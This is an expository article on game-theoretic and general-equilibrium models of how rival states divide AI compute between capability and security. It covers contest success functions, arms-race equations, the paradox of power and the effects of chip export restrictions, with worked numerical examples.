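# How rival states divide compute between AI capability and security: the models and what they predict

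## What is being divided, and what counts as security?

A state with AI computing power, or compute, can use it to build and run better AI or to protect itself against a rival state that also has compute. Computing time used for one purpose is unavailable for the other, and how much a state reserves for protection depends on what it expects its rival to do. Economists and political scientists have studied similar decisions for decades as "guns versus butter", where guns are arms and butter is everything people consume. Since about 2016, other researchers have modelled races to build powerful AI. The split of compute between capability and security falls between these two bodies of work, and most of what anyone can say about it draws on one or the other.

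### Compute and its scarcity

Compute comes mostly from accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, with the power, cooling and networks they need. The chips are used both for training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question or do a task. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures a nation's AI power largely by its total capacity in zettaFLOPS, where one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations a second. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age and expect them to become a basis of economic power, because AI agents running on them could do the work of a skilled labour force.

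A state can add a great deal of compute over a decade, but its supply is roughly fixed over a year or two. Clancy and Naugle describe how growth in AI exposes a shortage, which prompts investment, and new capacity then arrives after a delay that differs from one input to the next. A country with plenty of accelerators can still run short of the electricity or water to use them. Older data centres often cannot take the newest equipment without major upgrades, since it draws far more power and needs liquid cooling. Chip production is also concentrated in Taiwan, which leaves little spare capacity elsewhere. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents such frictions as adjustment costs on expanding the compute stock. Models that treat a state's compute as fixed therefore describe a short period, and their results should not be applied to decades.

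Within that period, computing time given to one use is unavailable for others, because an accelerator performs only so many operations per second. Suppose a state directs 1,000 chips for 30 days, which gives it 720,000 chip-hours. If it uses 180,000 of them to scan government networks for intruders, 540,000 remain for everything else, and it cannot recover the 180,000 later. A trained model, by contrast, is a file, and copying it leaves the original intact, though running each copy uses chip time.

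Let R be the stock of compute that a state can direct in a given period, k the part that builds or runs AI to raise output or technical ability (capability compute), and g the part that defends against, deters or coerces a rival (security compute). Then R = k + g, and the security share is g/R, a quarter in the example just given. In practice, a training run that improves a model for both chemists and a cyber command belongs to both k and g, but the simplest models are built on the assumption that no such overlap exists. Another assumption in these models is that the state decides how to divide the compute, although companies own much of the hardware.

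### Four meanings of "security"

In writing on AI, "security" can mean military strength, the protection of AI systems, the power to threaten a rival, or the avoidance of accidents.

Military strength is the oldest of these meanings. Compute contributes to it when AI steers drones, sorts intelligence or supports command decisions. Protection means stopping a rival from stealing the state's own model weights or wrecking the data centres that hold them. Hendrycks and colleagues count insiders and unpatched software among the weak points, and Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. Compute provides only some of this protection. States also pay for guards and concrete, so g measures only part of what they spend on protection.

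Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues model on nuclear deterrence, relies on the power to threaten. Any state that bids for AI dominance on its own can expect rivals to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by a strike on its data centres. A state can build this power by using compute to search a rival's systems for weaknesses, and the threat can deter the rival without being carried out.

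All three of these involve a rival state, and from here on "security" means the three together. Combining them in a single g loses a distinction, because protection preserves what a state already has, while the means of attack can shrink what its rival has. A rival that sees g rise may not be able to tell which of the two has grown.

Safety, by contrast, means protection against accidents with one's own AI, especially losing control of it. A state would have reason to test its models for dangerous behaviour even if it had no rival. Researchers do not use these terms consistently, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves discuss both malicious use and loss of control under the heading "AI security".

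Separating security from safety matters because rivalry may push them in opposite directions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two competing economies a "security utility" equal to its own AI capability minus the rival's capability times a coefficient for the intensity of the rivalry. If work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend) slows the growth of capability, a side that pauses to do more of it falls behind on this measure, and in equilibrium both sides cut alignment to the minimum. Counting alignment as security would make the model seem to predict that rivalry lowers security effort, which is close to the reverse of what it implies.

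Safety and security still overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so one country's safety failure can become another's security problem. A workable rule is to classify harms by their source, with a rival's deliberate act falling under security and a fault in a state's own system under safety.

### A game between two states

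Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. An invented example with two states, A and B, can introduce its vocabulary. Each state has 10 units of compute. It can choose light security, which uses 2 units and leaves 8 for capability, or heavy security, which uses 4 and leaves 6. Each unit of capability compute yields one unit of output. If both states choose the same level of security, each keeps what it produces. If they choose different levels, the state with heavy security takes half of the other's output.

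| | B: light security | B: heavy security |
|---|---|---|
| **A: light security** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 10 |
| **A: heavy security** | A gets 10, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

The states are the players, their options are strategies, and the numbers in the table are payoffs. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B stays light, A's best response is to go heavy, which gives it 10 instead of 8. If B goes heavy, A's best response is still to go heavy, which gives it 6 instead of 4. The same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. This game has exactly one, in which both states go heavy and get 6 each. Both would prefer light security on both sides, which would give them 8 each, but neither can bring that about alone, and without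 an enforceable agreement each has reason to break a promise to stay light. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

The result depends on the assumed numbers. A state with heavy security facing a light rival gets 6 plus whatever it seizes from the rival's 8, so heavy security beats the 8 from staying light only if the state seizes more than a quarter of the rival's output. Below a quarter, light security is the best response to either choice, and the dilemma disappears. The dilemma also changes if the seizure stays at half but three-quarters of what is seized is lost on the way. The heavy state then gets 7, less than the 8 it would get by staying light, while a light state facing a heavy one still gets only 4. This game, which game theorists call a stag hunt, has two equilibria, both light and both heavy, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other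 to do.

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which game describes AI competition. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show how the game can change. Building them may be a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them becomes a stag hunt under a few assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and works out the levels of cost at which each combination of choices is in their own interest. The dispute is over the payoffs, which have to come from outside the payoff table.

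Serious models of security competition let each state choose any split, rather than one of two fixed options. They also replace the crude rule about seizure with a contest success function, a formula that converts the two states' security efforts into shares of the prize.

### What a general-equilibrium model determines

In the example, the prize shrinks when both states go heavy, because their joint output falls from 16 to 12. Many models of contests instead assume a prize of fixed size. Keeping the prize at 16 here would overstate what is at stake by a third. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this complaint in 1989 about research on rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through transfers instead of production. He argued that a general-equilibrium model would normally determine the value of the prize instead of assuming it, and would account for what else the contestants could have done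 with their resources.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, present both approaches. They begin with two parties contesting a resource of fixed size, which they describe as a partial-equilibrium framework, and then move to a guns-and-butter model, in which the parties contest the output that remains after both have armed. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, finds that an additional contestant increases the total being contested in production and conflict models, such as guns-and-butter, because it produces something, whereas in rent-seeking models it only adds a claimant to a prize of fixed size.

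Models called "general equilibrium" differ in how much they include. The guns-and-butter models have no market and no price. A fuller analysis would also determine what chips cost once both states want more of them, what each state can then afford, and how today's split affects the later stock of compute. Existing models cover parts of this separately. *GATE* traces the effects of compute through training, inference and automation to output, savings and investment, but does not include rival states. *The Power Game* (2026) includes a price of compute that balances supply and demand, but its rivals are two AI laboratories.

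### Where the models come from

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing the causes of war as equations while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, presents it, follows the arms levels x and y of two countries over time. With the letters changed to keep k and g free, it reads:

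dx/dt = ρy − αx + u
dy/dt = σx − βy + v

In Richardson's model, each country adds arms in response to the other's arsenal (ρ and σ) and to constant grievances (u and v), and slows down as its own arsenal becomes a burden (α and β). Arms settle at a steady level if the product of the burdens, αβ, is greater than the product of the reactions, ρσ. For example, if both countries have a reaction of 1, a burden of 2 and a grievance of 3, each ends up with 3 units of arms. If the reaction is 2 and the burden is 1, both arsenals grow without limit. The equations describe, in Richardson's words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so the countries in them don't calculate anything. Richardson found support for the model in the growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Smith notes that processes purely internal to each country could produce the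 same curve, and that time-series evidence for stable equations of this type is limited. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 until about 1997, when the pattern seems to have broken down.

The economics of conflict treats the division as a calculated choice made with a limited budget. Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and seizing in 1954, but the subject drew little attention until Hirshleifer (1988), in *The analytics of continuing conflict*, treated individuals, groups and nations as weighing those two ways of getting an income. Stergios Skaperdas developed the approach in the 1990s, and Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim distinguished attack from defence within it. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, brought the problem into international relations. In his model, two states decide over an endless series of rounds how to divide limited resources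 between their own ends and military power, and whether to attack. He established conditions under which neither attacks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits the first formal model of an AI race to Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, whose 2016 work had competitors skimping on safety in order to win. More recent versions model states as the main competitors, as Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does with the United States and China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts older signalling games to study how a state could show that it would not abuse a decisive lead.

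Very little of this is about compute. Richardson's variables are arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a composite of labour and land, and *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005), whose players are countries, adds capital. Clancy and Naugle put compute at the centre of a contest between nations, but their model is a causal diagram without numbers, and it leaves out the trade-off with other uses of the same resources. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, uses units of research effort. Stafford and Trager also give a reason to be careful when applying results about arms to AI. If two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes little, whereas a state building its first nuclear weapon gains almost nothing until it finishes. They think AI research has some of both patterns but is closer to the second. If they are right, a formula in which each extra unit of effort adds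 slightly less than the one before could badly misjudge the value of the last units of compute.

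## How do two equal rivals split their compute in the basic model?

In the guns-and-butter model of Hirshleifer and Skaperdas, two states have equal stocks of compute, R. Each can choose any split between capability compute k and security compute g. A unit of capability compute yields a unit of output, so the states' joint output is k₁ + k₂, or 2R − g₁ − g₂. All of this output is open to dispute. No court or police force has authority over the states, so their shares depend only on how much security compute each has.

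Neither economist was writing about compute, but the algebra applies unchanged if a unit of compute can be used equally well for capability or security. The assumptions are harder to apply, especially the one that a rival could take everything a state produces. Equal stocks are also a simplification. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer of two unequal rivals tends to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

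### Turning security effort into shares

The usual contest success function depends on the ratio of the two efforts:

State 1's share = g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)

State 2 receives the rest, and if neither state has any security compute, each receives half. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. A state with twice its rival's security compute gets 59% of the output if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. As m grows without limit, the share of a state that is even slightly ahead approaches 100%. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's equations of combat, in which the larger force is certain to win, are this limiting case. Skaperdas suggests that the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

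The share can be either the probability that a state wins a war and takes all the output, or the fraction it receives in a peaceful division made under the threat of war. In this model, both readings give the same equilibrium as long as the states are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average outcome and not about how uncertain it is.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe four ways to derive the ratio formula, including from axioms and from random luck in battle. These derivations give reasons to use the formula beyond convenience, but they don't give a value for m. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas reviewed the field in 2007, they knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function for armed conflict. The values of m used below are therefore illustrative, as are all the numbers of units.

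### The equilibrium split

State 1's payoff is its share multiplied by the joint output:

V₁ = [g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)] × (2R − g₁ − g₂)

Suppose state 1 moves one small unit of compute from capability to security. Its share of the whole joint output goes up. Joint output falls by one unit, but state 1 would have received only its share of that unit, so it bears only part of the loss. At its best split the gain and the loss are equal:

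(rise in share per unit) × (joint output) = (share)

Equal rivals end up choosing the same g. Each then has a share of ½, an extra unit of security raises that share by m/(4g), and joint output is 2(R − g). Putting these into the condition gives

m/(4g) × 2(R − g) = ½

which simplifies to m(R − g) = g. Each state therefore has m units of security compute for every unit of capability compute, and its security share is

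g/R = m/(1 + m)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this result for two identical parties and show that the equilibrium is the only one. For two states with 100 units of compute each, it gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Security share | Security compute per state | Output each state ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67% | 67 | 33 |

The bottom row needs justification because many contest models do not allow m to exceed 1. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, explain that this limit ensures an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2025), in *Interconnected Contests*, add that above 1 such an equilibrium may not exist in their model, where players compete for prizes of given value and the cost of effort is subtracted separately. This problem does not arise in the guns-and-butter model. The logarithm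 of a state's payoff is the logarithm of its share plus the logarithm of joint output, and both are concave in g₁ for every positive m. The payoff therefore has a single peak, where the condition above holds.

The amount each state spends on security also depends on how much the prize responds to arming. If the prize stayed at 2R however much the states armed, each would spend mR/2 on security, which at m = 0.5 is 25 units instead of 33. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) likewise finds that, where the two can be compared, conflict models involve relatively more spending on redistribution than models with a fixed prize.

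The formula for the security share does not include R, so if both states double their compute, both double their security compute and the split stays the same. An advance in algorithms that doubles the output from each unit of capability compute in both countries also leaves the split unchanged, because it doubles both the value of what a state could win and the output it loses by moving a unit of compute from capability to security.

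The level of output can still affect whether the two states survive as independent rivals. Hirshleifer (1995) argues in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy, in which parties seize and defend resources with no authority above them, lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum the parties need to survive. In the example with 100 units, if each state needs at least 40 units of output to function, both meet that minimum in equilibrium as long as m is no higher than 1.5.

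### Why neither state can disarm alone

If the two states could bind themselves to maximise joint output, they would put nothing into security and produce 200 units, keeping 100 each. In the equilibrium with m = 1, each ends with 50, half the cooperative benchmark, and neither gains an advantage over the other. In general, the fraction lost equals the security share, m/(1 + m). This loss is waste only by the standard of two states that could trust each other completely. Security compute has no other use in the model, so the true loss would be smaller if it also, for example, improved protection against criminals.

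Suppose that both states are at the equilibrium and state 1 moves all its security compute to capability. Joint output rises from 100 to 150, but state 1's share falls to zero and state 2 takes all 150. If state 1 instead cuts its security compute from 50 units to 40, it receives 44% of 110, or 48.9, slightly less than the 50 it received at equilibrium. If both states cut to 40, each receives 60, so a state gains from cutting security only if its rival cuts too.

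Each state also gains by breaking a mutual promise to keep security compute low. If both hold it at 10 units, each ends with 90. If one state breaks the promise while the other keeps it, the first does best with about 35 units of security compute, which raises its own payoff to about 121 and cuts the other's to about 35. If both are unarmed, a state that adds a single unit of security compute gets all of the remaining 199 units of output. Hirshleifer proved in 1989, for a contest over a fixed prize, that under the ratio formula there is never an equilibrium in which both sides are unarmed, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas make the same point for the guns-and-butter model.

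In the continuous model, a state's best reply depends on how much compute its rival puts into security, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma with two options, heavy security is always the best reply. With m = 1, state 1's best reply to g₂ is √(2R·g₂) − g₂. If the rival puts 1 unit into security, the best reply is about 13. The best reply to 13 is about 38, the best reply to 38 is about 49, and the sequence settles at 50. The states choose once and at the same time, so this sequence is not a history of an arms race, but it shows why low levels of security cannot last. Once the rival's security exceeds 50, the best reply falls, because a rival that puts almost everything into security leaves little output to fight over. If the rival put all 100 units into security, the best reply would be only about 41.

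The model's results don't require a war. Skaperdas considers two countries that first choose their arms and then negotiate. If a war would destroy some of the output, both do better by dividing the output peacefully in proportion to their odds of winning. Each still needs arms to support its claim, so under this rule of division, settling peacefully doesn't reduce the resources they put into security. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that other bargaining rules lead to other levels of arming. The result also depends on the model having a single round, since states that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later.

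### When a rival can reach only part of the output

A rival cannot seize or block everything a state produces with its compute. If AI helps a country's hospitals read scans, most of the benefit stays with the patients, whatever happens to the state's position abroad. The contestable share, θ, is the fraction of output that the rival could take or deny, and each state keeps the remaining 1 − θ. Adding θ is an illustrative extension of the model, not a result from Garfinkel and Skaperdas.

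Take m = 1. An extra unit of security now wins a larger share of the contestable part only, which brings in θ × (R − g)/(2g). It costs the state the secure part of a unit of output, which would have been entirely its own, and half of the contestable part. Together these come to 1 − θ/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

g/R = θ/2

If everything is contestable, the security share is 50%, as before. It falls to 25% if half is contestable and to 10% if a fifth is. In the last case, states that start with 100 units each end with 90. A lower θ reduces security compute because each state has less to win and bears more of the output it gives up when it arms.

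Half of all resources is far more than countries spend on their armed forces. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate of over $2 trillion for world military spending in 2023, about 2.3% of world GDP, and warn that official figures leave out some intelligence and other defence costs. The formula gives 2.3% if m = 1 and θ is about 0.046, or if everything is contestable and m is about 0.024. We therefore can't tell from low spending whether states have little to take from one another or whether a lead in arms achieves little. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because it covers national budgets in a world of many states, most of which are not contesting each other's output.

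### Attack and defence as separate choices

So far, each unit of security compute has both protected a state's own output and helped it take the rival's. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Grossman and Kim separated these two activities in 1995, using a version of the ratio formula with a weight, φ, that favours one side when efforts are equal. That side is usually, but not always, the defender.

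A small illustrative model shows what the separation does. Let each state divide its security compute into defence d and attack a, and let it keep the fraction φd/(φd + (1 − φ)a) of its own output, where a is the rival's attack. If defence and attack are equal, the state keeps φ. In the equilibrium each state puts the same amount into attack as into defence, and its total security share is

g/R = 2(1 − φ)/(3 − 2φ)

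When neither activity has an advantage, φ is 0.5 and the security share is 50%, as in the basic model with m = 1. If a state keeps 80% of its output against an equal attack, the security share falls to 29%. If it keeps only 20%, the share rises to 62%. When defence is effective and needs little compute, both states therefore devote less compute to security, even though they are as willing to take from each other as before.

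The result also depends on the order of moves. Suppose that each state has already put 20 of its 100 units into defence, that both can see this, and that φ is 0.8. The first unit of attack would then capture one unit of the rival's output but reduce the attacker's own output by one unit, so attacking brings no gain and 20% of compute is enough for security. When the states choose everything at once, this outcome is not stable, because a state that expects no attack would move its defensive compute back into production. A state can therefore gain by visibly committing to defence. This is harder to do with compute than with a fortress, because the owner can reassign compute in minutes and a rival may be unable to tell what it is for.

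### More than two rivals

The ratio formula extends easily to any number of states. Each state's share is its own gᵐ divided by the sum of everyone's gᵐ. With n equal rivals, an extra unit of security raises a state's share by m(n − 1)/(n²g), the output at stake is n(R − g), and the state bears only 1/n of the output that it gives up. The same balancing of gain and loss as before leads to

g/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

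| Equal rivals | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 89% |

Each state spends a larger share of its compute on security when it has more rivals, because it expects to own a smaller part of the output its arming destroys and because its rivals hold more output that it could take. With m = 1 and 100 units each, a state ends with 50 if it has one rival, 33 if it has two and 20 if it has four.

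As Hausken observes, a newcomer still brings its own production, but whether joint output grows depends on m. At m = 1, the extra arming uses up exactly what the newcomer adds, so joint output is 100 whether there are two states or five. At m = 0.5, it grows from 133 with two states to 167 with five. At m = 2, it shrinks from 67 to 56, even though five states have two and a half times as much compute as two.

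These figures assume that every state contests every other state's output. The formula also implies that the outcome between any two states depends only on their own arms, not on a third state's. Neither assumption holds when states form alliances, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe overall than when everyone competes alone. The security share is also lower when the contestable share, θ, is below 1. At m = 1 the security share is θ(n − 1)/n, so if states can reach only a fifth of one another's output, three states would each put 13% of their compute into security, and five states would each put in 16%.

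### A formula under which both can stay unarmed

In his 1989 paper Hirshleifer called it a crucial flaw of the ratio formula that neither two-sided peace nor one-sided surrender can ever be an equilibrium, since both happen in the world. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts. It is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

State 1's share = 1 / (1 + e^(c(g₂ − g₁)))

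Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and c measures how sensitive the outcome is to a lead of one unit. Equal efforts again give equal shares, but a state with no security compute keeps part of the output even if its rival has some. With c = 0.01, for example, it keeps 38% against a rival with 50 units of security compute.

Start with both states unarmed and ask whether one unit of security is worth having. It raises state 1's share by c/4, and joint output is 2R, so the gain is cR/2. The cost is half a unit of output. Arming therefore does not pay if

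cR ≤ 1

and zero security on both sides is then a Nash equilibrium. If R is 100 and c is 0.01, a state that introduces 10 units of security compute while its rival has none raises its share only to 52.5%. Joint output falls to 190, and the state ends with 99.7 instead of the 100 that it had before. Under the ratio formula the same 10 units would have brought it all 190.

If cR is greater than 1, both states arm, and the equilibrium security share is 1 − 1/(cR). With 100 units of compute each, that share is 50% when c is 0.02 and 80% when c is 0.05. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, the prize is fixed at 100 and the sensitivity is 0.04, so two unarmed sides have no reason to arm and each gets 50. Peace is harder to sustain when the prize is output. With a fixed prize of 2R, the states would stay unarmed up to cR = 2, because a state that armed would lose a full unit of payoff for each unit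 of effort, instead of half a unit.

The two formulas differ in how much the first unit of security achieves against a rival that has none. Under the ratio formula, 1 unit against 0 is an infinite lead, so it raises the state's share from a half to everything. The logistic formula depends on the difference, which is only one unit, so the effect is small. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the formulas to different assumptions about luck: the ratio formula follows if chance multiplies each side's effort, and the logistic formula follows if chance adds to it. Zero multiplied by good luck is still zero, so a state with no security cannot beat a rival that has some, but it can if luck is additive. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, consider additive luck equally plausible in some applications.

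Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, also concludes that conflict is not inevitable, even when the parties meet only once. He warns that one side can still dominate the other when they cooperate, so an equilibrium without arms may be unfair.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply to something like an ideal battle, on uniform ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He expected the difference form to apply where the weaker side has refuges, where information is poor, and where the winner gets tired or distracted. He also argued that a force gains the most in battle when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The logistic curve is steepest at that point, whereas the ratio curve with m at or below 1 has diminishing returns from the first unit on. Ewerhart likewise cites accounts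 of military practice in which extra troops bring increasing returns until a side outnumbers its opponent and decreasing returns after that.

Two features of cyberattacks favour using the ratio form for compute. A piece of attack software keeps working on every system that has the same flaw, and a very small effort may be enough to break into a network that nobody is watching. The argument against the ratio form is that a state with no security compute is rarely defenceless. It has guards, networks with no outside connection and perhaps nuclear weapons, and an attacker seldom knows what it will find. Suppose this other protection is worth b units of security compute to each state, so that state 1's share becomes (g₁ + b)/(g₁ + g₂ + 2b). Each state then chooses g = (R − b)/2. With R at 100 and b at 50, each state puts 25% of its compute into security instead of 50%, and when b reaches 100,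 neither puts any into security. The ratio formula therefore rules out unarmed peace only if nothing except compute protects a state, which is a strong assumption because countries already have armies.

The choice of formula also affects how the split changes as compute grows. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, states that grow from 100 to 400 units each still put half into security, so each state's capability compute rises from 50 to 200 units. Under the logistic formula with c = 0.01, each state puts its first 100 units into capability and every unit beyond that into security. At 400 units, each therefore has a security share of 75% and still only 100 units of capability compute. This result holds only if a one-unit lead matters as much when stocks are large as when they are small. If a lead instead matters relative to the size of the systems being attacked and defended, c falls as stocks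 grow, and the states could stay below the threshold for spending on security throughout.

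## What happens when one state has much more compute?

Suppose state 1 has 120 units of compute and state 2 has 80, and they contest all of their output as before, under the ratio formula with m = 1. In equilibrium, each puts 50 units into security. That leaves state 1 with 70 for capability and state 2 with 30, so joint output is 100. Because their security efforts are equal, each state gets an income of 50, even though state 1 started with 50% more compute.

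In 1991, Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller contenders in a power struggle often gain ground on richer ones, because it is rational for them to put relatively more into the fight. He called this the paradox of power, since one might expect the strong to grow stronger. He used the idea to explain, among other things, why politics moves income from rich to poor, but he did not apply it to compute.

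### Why the poorer state puts in a larger share

With unequal stocks, the condition for each state's best split becomes

g₁ = m × (state 2's share) × (joint output)
g₂ = m × (state 1's share) × (joint output)

If state 1 had more security compute than state 2, it would also have the larger share, and the two equations would then require state 2 to have more. They can both hold only if the efforts are equal, at

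g = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

This formula depends only on the total stock of compute. An extra unit of security wins a share of the joint output that is worth the same to both states, so they want the same amount of security. Each puts 50 units into security, which is 42% of the leader's compute and 62.5% of State 2's. State 2 does well because the leader produces 70 of the 100 units in dispute.

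A lead in algorithms has a different effect from a lead in chips, because chips can be used for either capability or security, whereas a better training method may raise only the output of capability compute. Skaperdas shows that in this model the less productive country has the larger arsenal, because it gives up less output for each unit it moves into arms. Suppose two states have 100 units of compute each, and state 1 gets two units of output from every unit of capability compute while state 2 gets one. State 1 then puts 44 units into security and state 2 puts in 62. State 1's payoff is 62 and state 2's is 88, compared with 50 each if they were equally productive. Skaperdas also cites work by Gonzalez, who found conditions under which a country would refuse a superior technology offered free. He warns against taking the link between productivity and weakness literally, since it can fail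 when the relationship between resources and output is more complex.

### The point at which the weaker state stops producing

State 2 can match its rival's security only if it has enough compute. Setting its whole stock equal to g gives the largest lead at which it still can:

R₁/R₂ = (2 + m)/m

When m is 1, the limit is 3 to 1. This is an illustrative derivation from the model, not a published result. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, contains a similar result for two nations disputing a prize of fixed value. The poorer nation runs out of resources for the fight when its resources are worth less than a quarter of the prize. A ratio of 3 to 1 likewise leaves the weaker state with a quarter of all compute.

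Past the limit, the weaker state reaches a corner solution, where it puts all its compute into security and produces nothing. Suppose the stocks are 182 and 18. The rival puts all 18 units into security, and the leader's best reply is √(200 × 18) − 18, or 42. Joint output is then 140. The leader has 42 of the 60 units of security compute, so it receives 70% of the output, or 98 units, and the rival receives the other 42. The leader has about ten times the rival's compute but about 2.3 times its income. If the states settle peacefully, all of the rival's income comes from what the leader concedes to it.

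With m = 1, the leader's income past the limit is √(1 + R₁/R₂) − 1 times its rival's. It therefore needs eight times the compute to get twice the income, and 15 times the compute to get three times the income. A more decisive contest favours the leader:

| Decisiveness (m) | Lead at which the weaker state stops producing | Leader's income relative to its rival's, with 182 units against 18 |
|---|---|---|
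| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 10 times |

Hirshleifer himself noted that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough. In this example, m must be slightly above 3 for the leader's advantage in income to exceed its advantage in compute.

A leader beyond the 3 to 1 limit is right to plan for the worst, because at the corner solution its rival does put everything into arms. The leader in the example then puts only 23% of its compute into security. Such planning is too pessimistic when the players are equal. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), an equal player who plans for the worst puts about 41% of its resources into arms, which is the best reply to a rival that puts everything into arms.

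### Restricting a rival's chips

A state that controls the supply of chips can try to enlarge its lead by reducing its rival's stock. Keep the leader at 120 units with m = 1, and let the rival's compute fall:

| Rival's compute | Leader's security compute | Rival's security compute | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
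| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |

Removing the first 40 units of the rival's compute makes the leader worse off. When the rival's stock falls from 80 to 60, the rival cuts security by 5 units and capability by 15. The leader had a claim to half of that lost output. It can move 5 units from security to capability, but this makes up for only part of the loss, so its payoff falls by 5. The rival's payoff falls by the same amount, so the leader gains no relative advantage.

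At 40 units, the rival has no capability compute left. Any further loss reduces its security effort, so the leader's share of output rises and the leader can use less compute to defend that share. The leader regains its original payoff of 50 when the rival has 24.5 units. A restriction therefore has to remove almost 70% of the rival's compute before the leader gains anything, and a half-enforced one would leave the leader worse off than no restriction.

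These results depend heavily on the assumption that all output is open to dispute. With m = 1, and as long as the weaker state still produces something, an illustrative extension to a contestable share θ gives

Leader's payoff = (1 − θ)R₁ + θ(R₁ + R₂)/4

If each state can contest only a fifth of the other's output, the leader with 120 units receives 106 and the rival with 80 receives 74. Cutting the rival to 40 units lowers the leader's payoff by 2 units, compared with 10 when all output is contested. The gap between their payoffs also doubles, from 32 to 64, so a leader that cares mainly about staying ahead would now favour the restriction. The paradox also shrinks. With 182 units against 18, the leader receives 6.4 times as much as its rival, and the rival keeps producing until the lead reaches 19 to 1.

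The leader's payoff no longer falls if the states dispute something that neither produces, such as territory. In the lecture notes' version, with a fixed prize and m = 1, taking resources from the poorer nation doesn't affect the richer one until the poorer has too little left for its preferred effort. After that, the richer nation gains. Mild chip restrictions therefore backfire only if the leader has a real claim on what its rival makes with its compute.

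### Objections to the paradox

*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* points out that its version of the result is close to an assumption, because fighting skill in the model doesn't depend on wealth. A much poorer country can fight just as well as a rich one. But a state with far more compute probably also has better chips and more experienced engineers. In the example with 120 and 80 units, if each unit of the leader's security compute counted for four of its rival's, the leader would put half as much compute into security as its rival and still receive two-thirds of the output.

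Skaperdas raises a broader difficulty. Initial resources have little effect on power when states are risk-neutral and their outputs are interchangeable. When states dislike risk, or produce different things that are worth more together, a larger stock generally does bring more power. The 1991 model already contains a way to represent such complementarity. As a restatement of Hirshleifer's equations sets out, joint income can take the form

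Joint output = (k₁^(1/s) + k₂^(1/s))ˢ

where s = 1 is the simple sum used so far and a higher s means that each state's production adds more to the value of the other's. As an illustration, let s be 2 and m be 1. The state with 120 units now puts 53 into security against its rival's 45 and receives 54% of the output. This weakens the paradox only slightly, but it changes the case for chip restrictions a good deal. Cutting the rival from 80 units to 15 lowers the leader's payoff from 107 to 87, whereas in the basic model the same cut raised it from 50 to 60.

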